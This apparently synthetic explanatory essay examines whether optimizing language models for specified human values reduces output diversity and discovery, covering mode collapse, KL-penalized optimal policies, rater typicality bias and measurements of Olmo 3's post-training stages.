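# Does Optimizing for Specified Human Values Foreclose Novelty and Discovery?

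## The question and its basic concepts

An optimizer is any process that searches among possible actions or outputs for those that score highest on some measure. Sometimes the measure is a specification of what people value, which may be a written list, a set of ratings, or a scoring model that developers have fitted to such ratings. One worry is that a strong optimizer of this kind will produce little beyond what the specification names. Outcomes would become more alike, and people would miss discoveries that nobody could have written into the specification, including discoveries about what is worth valuing.

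Story writing provides a small, well-measured example. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy from every stage of training. The base model had learned only to continue text. The other versions had also gone through post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer well. Each version wrote sixteen stories for every prompt. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the post-trained story better than the base model's in more than 97 percent of pairs. But the post-trained stories were less varied. On a count that discounts stories for resembling one another, the sixteen stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones from the base model and only about 2.6 from the post-trained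 versions.

This doesn't affect someone who wants one good story, but an editor who wants sixteen different ones has lost more than half the range. The cause is less clear than the effect. Averaged over fifteen tasks, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering lost most of its variety while learning to imitate sample answers from two other models, before any training on rewards began.

### Three claims that can come apart

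The worry conflates three claims. The uniformity claim is that a strong optimizer concentrates on one or a few of the many acceptable answers, a pattern researchers call mode collapse. The discovery claim is that the optimizer misses valuable things nobody knew to ask for. The moral-growth claim is that optimizing for today's values would keep people from changing those values in ways they would endorse as improvements after learning and reflection.

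Uniform output is compatible with discovery. A program that prints the same proof every time has no variety, but it has still found something if nobody had proved the theorem before. In mathematical reasoning, when developers reward a model only for correct final answers, its first attempt tends to improve, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts often falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common reading that the model can now do less. Once a model has solved a problem even once in the few tries that training allows, more training on that problem adds almost nothing to its many-attempt score but keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most. The overall many-attempt score can therefore fall even if the model has learned to solve some new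 problems.

A set of answers can easily be varied without containing a discovery. Sixteen programs that all fail, for example, can differ from one another and still be useless. On a set of programming exercises called HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues attributed more than 90 percent of the diversity that Olmo 3 lost to the removal of wrong answers.

Models that lose variety during training sometimes lose accuracy too. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) followed models from two families through long training for correct answers. Under five training recipes, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly, and the models lost distinct ways of solving problems as this happened. In their mathematical account, training pushes probability onto a single strategy, but solving a varied set of problems requires several. A modified method, which prompts for different strategies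 and stops any one from dominating, stayed stable and beat the standard recipes by up to 13.4 percentage points. So optimizing for an objective can narrow a model enough to hurt its performance on that objective, at least on problems with known answers.

The moral-growth claim depends on neither of the others. An optimizer whose list of values leaves out animal suffering could produce varied new medicines, cuisines and mathematics every year, yet the omission would remain for as long as people could not amend the list. Conversely, the residents of a town where every house looks alike may argue freely about ethics. Karouzos and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language models, whose output can stay statistically varied while whole viewpoints disappear from it, or look uniform while the stances that matter most survive. Their measurements can detect narrowing but cannot identify which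 perspectives were lost. The extreme form of blocked moral growth is lock-in, a state in which some feature of society, such as its ruling values, becomes very hard to change.

### Objectives, policies and rewards

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize. A policy is the rule by which the system acts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70 degrees Fahrenheit and nothing otherwise, and it might learn the policy of running the heater whenever the temperature is below 70. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. It may spread its probability over thousands of replies or put nearly all of it on one, and the uniformity claim is about which of these outcomes training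 produces.

Specified values are human values as someone has written them down or measured them for a system. They differ from what people actually value, and from what people would come to value with more experience. The thermostat's temperature range is a proxy for comfort that leaves out humidity, the heating bill and the needs of someone with a fever.

Developers of language models often specify values indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. Lambert calls the resulting reward a proxy for human preferences. A system that optimizes a proxy strongly enough can raise its score without serving the preferences, so developers usually hold the model near the reference policy, which is the model as it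 was before reward training. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, lowers the training objective as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. A larger penalty coefficient, written as beta, keeps the model closer to the reference policy and leaves less room to raise the reward. An exact formula gives the policy that best balances reward against penalty, and much of the mathematical argument about uniformity depends on the form of that formula.

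A verifiable reward replaces the reward model of human taste with a program that checks the answer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues used a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Such a program might compare a final number with the known answer or check a formal proof. This kind of reward is harder to earn by pleasing the judge. But it covers only what a program can check, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether its method is new or has been used a thousand times.

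### Diversity, novelty and open-endedness

Diversity is the number of different kinds that exist at one time, while novelty depends on whether a kind has appeared before. A seed bank is diverse but may hold nothing new. A laboratory that publishes one paper a year, always on an unheard-of subject, produces novelty without diversity at any given moment. Change alone guarantees neither, since a game-playing program can cycle through the same few strategies forever.

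A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as papers, aircraft designs or ways of playing a game. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. The error of that prediction is written ℓ(t, T), and E denotes its average over chance.

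The sequence is novel if something less predictable always lies further ahead. For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An open-ended system meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a physics student who has read only Newton's mechanics. The student would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading each paper would make the later ones easier to predict.

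Random noise fails the test even though no two stretches of it are the same. An observer watching static on a television gradually learns that every pixel is random. From then on, no future frame is harder to predict, on average, than any other, so the static is no longer novel. If someone instead keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch may bring a surprise, but having seen the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

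The definition depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse, and already familiar to an alien who knows far more about flight. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition while noting this subjectivity. Hughes and colleagues reply that once someone fixes the observer, open-endedness can be measured by testing how well people predict the system. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes a test based on whether continued improvement requires a learner to keep acquiring useful information at a rate that does not approach zero. Unlimited rewards or an infinite set of actions are not enough to meet this test.

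AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is the example in Hughes and colleagues that is hardest to reconcile with the discovery claim. Its objective was fixed and narrow, yet during training it produced a sequence of strategies that was both novel and learnable for human observers, since the strategies surprised experts and people improved by studying them. A fixed objective therefore does not by itself rule out discovery, though it does not ensure that discovery is thorough. Other researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to use.

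Hughes and colleagues judged that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because an observer who had fully modeled their fixed training data would no longer be surprised by what they produced. They allowed that retraining on new data, or combining ideas under some outside test of validity, could change this. Neither condition requires the artifacts to be good, so a steady supply of ingenious new weapons could satisfy both.

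### Counting variety, and comparing the count

Counting distinct answers is a poor measure of diversity because it ignores how common each answer is. If 998 people out of a thousand name the oak, one names the elm and one names the ash, the count is three, even though almost everyone gave the same answer. The effective number corrects for this by giving the number of equally common types that would be as diverse as the observed mix. It equals the exponential of the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each type.

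If three answers have shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, the common answer contributes −0.8 × ln 0.8, or about 0.179, to the entropy, and each rare one contributes −0.1 × ln 0.1, or about 0.230. The entropy is therefore about 0.639, and e raised to that power is about 1.9, so the three answers count as roughly 1.9 equally common ones. Three equal shares would count as exactly 3. Entropy without the exponential is a misleading measure of diversity because it is logarithmic. *On Location Relevance and Diversity in Human Mobility Data* (2020) compares two populations with eight and sixteen equally common types. Their entropies are 3 and 4 bits, though the second population is twice as diverse as the first.

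The effective number belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare types, and *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) warns that scientists may choose, knowingly or not, the measure that best supports the conclusion they want. The choice of what to count can matter just as much. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from fifteen language models. The effective number was 6.23 when they counted every comparison, including those in replies that offered several, but 1.86 among the 617 replies that committed to one metaphor. A score of 1.86 could mean either two evenly matched metaphors or one dominant metaphor and a few rare ones. Here one metaphor dominated, since 85 percent of the single-metaphor replies compared time to a river.

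Whether language models' answers are unusually similar depends on the comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported that language models repeat themselves and also resemble one another. They measured how close replies were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. For comparison, they used pairs of replies to different prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any writer who stays on topic, human or machine, would score higher than that. They instead used pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and found typical scores of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent of pairs above 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.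 Human answers may also overlap, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither team had a usable set of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares language models with people. Asked to name a tree, 105 models gave "oak" 95 percent of the time, against 31 percent of people's first answers. Over fourteen such categories, with one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. The pattern reversed for "country". Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models almost never did and spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

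## Why maximizing a fixed reward concentrates on few outcomes

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways, which earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) is the reward for that answer, the expected reward is

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y).

This expression is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second answer to the first raises the average reward by 0.001, whether the second answer holds 90 percent of the probability or only 1 percent. The average is therefore highest when the first answer has all the probability and the second has none, even if the second is nearly as good. This would not happen under an objective that gave less value to repeated copies of an answer.

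The exception is when several answers tie for the top reward, because every way of dividing the probability among them then gives the same expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that verifiable rewards routinely create ties, because every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. A model that always outputs the same correct proof and a model that spreads its output over every correct proof both score 1. Expected reward alone therefore allows collapse onto one correct proof but doesn't require it.

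### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the objective becomes

J_β(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

where q(y) is the reference policy's probability of answer y. Each further point of probability on an answer now costs more than the last one did, so the penalty can halt the move toward a single answer.

The stopping point follows from a short calculation. A small addition to the probability of y changes the objective at the rate R(y) − β ln[p(y)/q(y)] − β. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still raise the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives the optimal policy:

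p*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ q(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman shows that the optimum is unique by rewriting the objective as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. That divergence is zero only when p and p* are identical.

Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z and leaves their odds:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [q(a)/q(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β).

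If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at β = 0.1 the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a commonly used value, they exceed 10⁴³ to 1. The odds are the same whether the 0.1 gap reflects real quality, noise in a reward model or bias in the ratings used to train it.

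*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability as long as the reference policy does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. But that probability can be very small. If a story has one chance in 22,000 of being generated, an editor who asks for sixteen stories will almost certainly not see it.

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor equals 1 and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer 90 percent of the time, a second correct answer 1 percent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Perfect training with a very small β removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones at about 98.9 and 1.1 percent, so the effective number of answers is about 1.06. Lowering β further would not make the second answer more common.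 This matters for discovery because a truly new idea is presumably one that the reference policy seldom produces.

A rare answer can become more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher, and β sets how much higher it must be. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the common answer has a reward of 0.75, and a rarer one, about a seventh as likely under the reference policy, has a reward of 1.0. By the formula, the optimal policy favors the common answer when β is above about 0.13 and the higher-reward one when β is below that.

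### Designed to collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of diversity often results from the objective itself rather than from a failure of training. The best possible policy concentrates on few outcomes if rewards differ and β is small, or if rewards are equal and the reference probabilities are very unequal. In these cases, more computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that policy.

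This seems right for unequal rewards. But when rewards are equal, an optimum that preserves the reference policy's odds is only as lopsided as that policy. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, so does the optimum.

One popular remedy is to change the penalty. KL divergence is not symmetric, and many researchers expect the reversed version, forward KL, to spread probability more widely. GX-Chen and colleagues find that a forward KL penalty changes the optimum but still never raises the probability of a rare answer relative to an equally rewarded common one. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about replacing the standard penalty with other measures of the distance between distributions. Such a change may well slow the loss of variety during training even if it does not change the odds at the optimum.

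GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward instead. In the example with reference probabilities of 90 and 1 percent, the rare correct answer would draw level with the common one if it earned an extra β ln 90, or about 4.5β. At β = 0.01 that is a bonus of only 0.045. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works out such bonuses automatically. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm takes as its anchor z the good answer with the highest reference probability. It then gives every good answer y the reward

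R(z) + β[ln q(z) − ln q(y)]

and leaves the rewards of all other answers unchanged. When this reward goes into the optimal-policy formula, q(y) cancels, and every good answer ends up with the same probability.

In the clearest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to print either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Under the standard objective, all but one of the runs ended up printing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model already produced more often before training. Many of the MARA runs printed the two numbers at nearly equal rates and were just as accurate.

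The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On open-ended questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 under GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer with the average of a group sampled for the same prompt. It was 4.14 or 4.62 under MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. A separate measure of differences in meaning did not improve. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task but did not widen the range of chemical structures.

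MARA's formula also has two drawbacks. It equalizes the probabilities of individual outputs, not ideas, so an idea with a thousand good wordings still gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. It also stops the reference policy from keeping unlikely answers unlikely once they score above the threshold, so an odd answer that scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model becomes as likely as the good ones.

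### How training can narrow a model further

The formula does not fully explain the test with the two numbers. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the untrained model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, something during training must have pushed the runs onto one number.

Models may concentrate on few outcomes partly because they cannot represent the optimal policy exactly. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy at very small β is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. This policy keeps all the variety among the correct answers.

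Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first symbol matches the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the filtered model's effective number is about seven. The trained model could base each symbol only on the one before it, so it had no memory of the first symbol when it chose the last. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone. Repeating one symbol is a reliable way to be correct without memory, and when β is small, training favors that reliability over almost any amount of variety. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) likewise describes the standard method as seeking a single peak more aggressively as β shrinks.

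Dymetman predicts qualitatively, but does not prove, that the result extends to language models, which can look back over their whole text. But a toy model without the memory restriction also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy, even though it could represent the filtered model exactly.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the learning process that expected reward sets up. In their simplified model, each outcome i has an adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability p_i. Its advantage a_i is its reward minus the current average. Training raises the score at the rate p_i a_i, because a model learns from an outcome only as often as it samples it. The odds between two outcomes then change according to

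d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains probability faster, which makes it even more common and speeds up its gains further. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards and regardless of any KL penalty.

The paper's equation supports a weaker claim. If every outcome earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. A policy that already favors some outcomes keeps favoring them, but no more strongly than before.

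Now suppose two outcomes, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, earn 1 and a third, with probability p₃, earns 0. The average reward is 1 − p₃, so both winners have an advantage of p₃. The logarithm of their odds grows at the rate (p₁ − p₂)p₃, so the likelier winner's lead grows, but more slowly as failures become rare. Starting from probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent, the odds between the winners rise from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1 by the time failures are down to 1 percent. They reach about 23 to 1 when failures are down to 0.1 percent, but getting there from 1 percent takes roughly eight times as long as getting to 1 percent did. With unlimited training, one winner would end up with all the probability, but the growth is far slower than the exponential runaway that Sinha and colleagues describe.

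A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy, so that at the optimum every outcome keeps some probability. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) tested a case with 100 possible actions, in which two separate blocks of 25 earned the same reward. GRPO covered both blocks at every penalty strength β above zero. Self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would say after seeing a correct answer, collapsed onto one block at every β. Common answers serve as the example more often, and answers that resemble the example get more reinforcement. Equally correct answers are therefore reinforced unequally, and the penalty cannot undo that.

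The sampling effect that Sinha and colleagues identify still matters for rare answers that are better than the common ones. With two answers worth 1.0 and 0.9, their equation always moves probability toward the better one, but the log-odds move about 250 times more slowly when the better answer has a probability of 0.1 percent than when it has 50 percent. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and an answer that is never sampled gets no direct reinforcement.

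In their grid experiment, a program could reach one goal by 35 paths and another, equally rewarded, by only seven. If every path were equally likely, the first goal would get about 83 percent of the visits. Training with GRPO raised that share to nearly 100 percent, even though the program had found both goals early on and received a bonus for spreading probability.

Sinha and colleagues cancel the effect by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. A rare success then counts for more each time it appears. In their mathematical model, training converges to a state where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the algorithm estimates the probabilities from how often each outcome appears in a group of samples, and sets a minimum for these estimates so that very rare outcomes don't receive enormous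 weights.

They tested this on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions. The share of solutions that the trained model found rose from 16 to 44 percent on puzzles that required inferring cause-and-effect graphs, from 32 to 90 percent on reconstructing block structures from a top-down view, and from 9.5 to 61 percent on logical expressions. These gains depend on the settings. The 44 percent was the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and minimum value, and the worst was only 17.6 percent.

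The molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task, the standard algorithm found one molecule above the threshold, while the version with inverse scaling found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues reported 5,433 for the same standard algorithm on a task of the same name, so the test conditions must have differed greatly.

Making probability proportional to reward can also give mediocre answers most of the probability. If one excellent answer earns a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets only about 9 percent of the probability. The method suits problems where answers are either valid or worthless and a program can tell when two answers are the same, unlike essay prompts, which meet neither condition.

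### When lost strategies cost accuracy

The collapse described so far reduced variety. In Huang and colleagues' long training runs, it eventually reduced accuracy as well. The five training methods that failed were GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with each of two penalties for moving away from the reference policy (the usual KL penalty and a symmetric alternative). The models came from the Qwen and Phi families.

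Huang and colleagues tracked an index that rises when different sampled answers push the model's parameters in the same direction, a sign that the answers no longer represent separate strategies. The index crossed its alarm level before accuracy fell, which suggests that the loss of strategies came first.

They also prove that a penalty of fixed strength can fail. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy. For the KL penalty, this follows from the same exponential formula, with strategies in place of answers.

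Suppose two strategies are equally common, and one succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. If training could keep each strategy's successes and discard its failures, the odds at very small β would be only 9 to 8. But Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of answers that training strengthens or weakens together, and their proof treats the mix within each group as roughly constant, so a strategy's successes and failures become more or less common together. If each strategy's success rate serves as its reward, the gap is 0.1, and at β = 0.01 the odds become 22,000 to 1. Training can therefore favor one method over another even when it rewards their correct answers equally. Huang and colleagues add that how strongly training favors a strategy depends on the whole training set, so a correct but specialized method can lose out to a general one such as brute-force computation.

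A large enough β would preserve several strategies, so the theorem does not show that every penalty fails. But a β that large would limit the improvement that training is meant to produce. The proof of concentration also assumes that no two strategies are equally fit, which is plausible for real problems.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model writes four short suggestions for how to approach each problem, without calculations or answers. During training, an extra term in the objective slows strategies that are growing faster than the others and strengthens those that lag. The largest gain in average accuracy came with the smaller Qwen model on the 2026 edition of a competitive American mathematics exam, where it scored 56.7 percent, compared with 43.3 percent under the best standard recipe. With 128 attempts per problem, the advantage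 on that exam grew to 32.6 percentage points. The larger, older Qwen model gained only 1.6 to 3.4 points across four tests.

The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the strategies in balance. This is better evidence than the timing of the warning index that losing strategies hurts accuracy. The one exception was a multiple-choice science test with four options, where concentration did not necessarily lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers.

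Mesh Learning's weak point for discovery is its list of suggestions. The list protects approaches that another model can already generate, so it doesn't protect a method nobody has thought of.

### Choosing a different target

Collapse thus comes from particular objectives and from the way models learn from samples, not from optimization itself. In the test with two numbers, GX-Chen and colleagues optimized just as hard with MARA as without it, but the results with MARA were varied because the adjusted objective had a varied optimum.

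Some researchers would train the model directly toward a chosen distribution, for example by minimizing the forward KL divergence from that distribution to the model. This heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to any answer that the distribution makes likely. It differs from adding a forward KL penalty to the reward, which GX-Chen and colleagues found inadequate. The direct method needs samples from the target distribution, which nobody has in advance. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates the method within each group of answers that the model has just produced. The algorithm computes how probability should be divided within the group, given the rewards, and adds a term that moves the model toward that division while ordinary training continues to raise the reward.

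Such an objective can preserve a good answer once the model has sampled it. It can't reweight an answer that the model never samples, and it gives the model no incentive to keep one that the reward scores as bad. How much variety survives therefore depends heavily on the reward, which for most writing and conversation comes from human ratings.

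## How training on human ratings narrows language model output

No program can check whether a story is moving or a piece of advice is kind, so for most writing and conversation the reward comes from people's judgments. Under the optimal-policy formula, equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference policy. How much training narrows a model therefore depends partly on whether people rate equally good answers equally, and on what developers do when people disagree.

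### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor text that feels familiar, even when it is no better than the alternative. This "typicality bias" fits older findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after seeing them often and to judge statements that are easy to process as truer and of higher quality.

Their model adds the bias to the reward. As a measure of how typical an answer y is, they use its probability q(y) under the reference policy, which learned to predict a huge body of existing text. The reward becomes

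R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln q(y),

where R_true(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimal-policy formula makes p*(y) proportional to

q(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than one, and raising probabilities to a power above one shifts probability toward answers that were already common.

Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. Perfect training on an unbiased reward would leave those shares unchanged. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent γ is 3. Cubing the shares and rescaling them gives about 78, 17 and 5 percent, which reduces the effective number of jokes from 2.8 to 1.9. With α unchanged and β at 0.01, γ is 21, and the model produces the first joke more than 99.99 percent of the time.

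Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

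However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly organized answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, so some of the measured bias may be good judgment. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that quality falls when text is either very predictable or very unpredictable.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictability as an average per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers 100 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. If the reward keeps the same scale, γ would be about 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.01. So the test supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

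Replacing human raters with AI judges probably doesn't remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reviews earlier experiments in which language models acting as judges preferred text they could easily predict, whoever wrote it. In one, an AI judge of creative writing preferred a typical AI style to people's less predictable writing.

### One reward for people who disagree

Raters share a typicality bias. A different problem arises when raters want different things and developers fit a single reward function to all their ratings.

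The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the odds that a rater prefers answer a to answer b are exp[R(a) − R(b)]. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer an answer that stresses individual freedom and 45 percent prefer one that stresses duty to family. The fitted reward gap is then ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds between them are (55/45)^(1/β). At β = 1, these odds match the raters' split. At β = 0.1, they are about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the minority's answer about 12 percent of the time when it gives one of the two. At β = 0.01, they are about 500 million to 1.

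Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) state a general result in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. If every answer expressing one view earns at least Δ more reward than every answer expressing the opposing view, the optimal policy's odds of expressing the higher-reward view are at least exp(Δ/β) times the reference policy's. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, so does the probability of the lower-reward view, however small Δ is. The condition is strict, since a well-written answer expressing the minority view could outscore a clumsy one expressing the majority view. Even if the condition fails, when β is small enough and no answers tie for the highest score, the highest-scoring answer takes nearly all the probability, and it expresses only one of the views.

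More ratings would not help, because they would only measure the 55–45 split more precisely. The majority's favorite also does not always win. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that fitting one reward to raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats in each person's ranking and adds up the results. Suppose 51 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of a majority, but it scores 102 and B scores 149. Pooling can thus reward an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable, but a reward maximizer will still concentrate on that answer.

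*Artificial Hivemind* found that people often disagree about which of two replies is better. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgments of replies to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each reply or pair of replies. Scores from reward models and AI judges tracked average human ratings less well when the replies were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of that drop is statistical, because any scorer's correlation with ratings tends to fall when the ratings cover a narrower range. The drop still matters for training, because a reward model that gives different scores to replies people like equally creates a gap that a small β then magnifies.

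### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Under the two mechanisms, variety should fall when a model trains on preferences. Karouzos and colleagues measured when it fell, using 13 versions of Olmo 3 and 15 tasks that ranged from algebra and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between a version's 16 answers to the same prompt.

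The versions belong to three lines of training that share a base model. Models in the Think line reason at length before answering, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finish with reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line uses only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

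| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Think line lost variety early, when it was trained to imitate about 2.3 million answers by two other models, a stage that used no preference data. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model and imitated answers from a wider range of sources. It regained a median of 40 percent of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of the variety it had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on the Think line because little variety remained to remove.

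Other model families show different patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 family, Zhang and colleagues found that variety fell at both stages. On their scale for poems, the base model scored 45.4, the fine-tuned model 20.8 and the model after DPO 10.8. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested how well models follow instructions to answer at random with stated probabilities. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the developer of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage of post-training.

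Preference data is therefore one of several causes. The Olmo 3 results also don't isolate the effect of human raters' taste, because a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs in the Instruct line.

The RL-Zero line kept its variety partly because it improved less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its versions were right on 50 to 61 percent of first attempts, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. Variety also depended on the kind of reward. Versions trained on instructions with checkable requirements kept 99 percent of the base model's variety on average, and those trained on passing program tests kept 88 percent.

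Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained. On mathematics it was 57 to 64 percent, and on one set of programming exercises it was 38 percent. Little of the loss remained on HumanEval, another programming test, but this may understate the narrowing, because the Think line's correct solutions were much alike on a separate measure of program structure.

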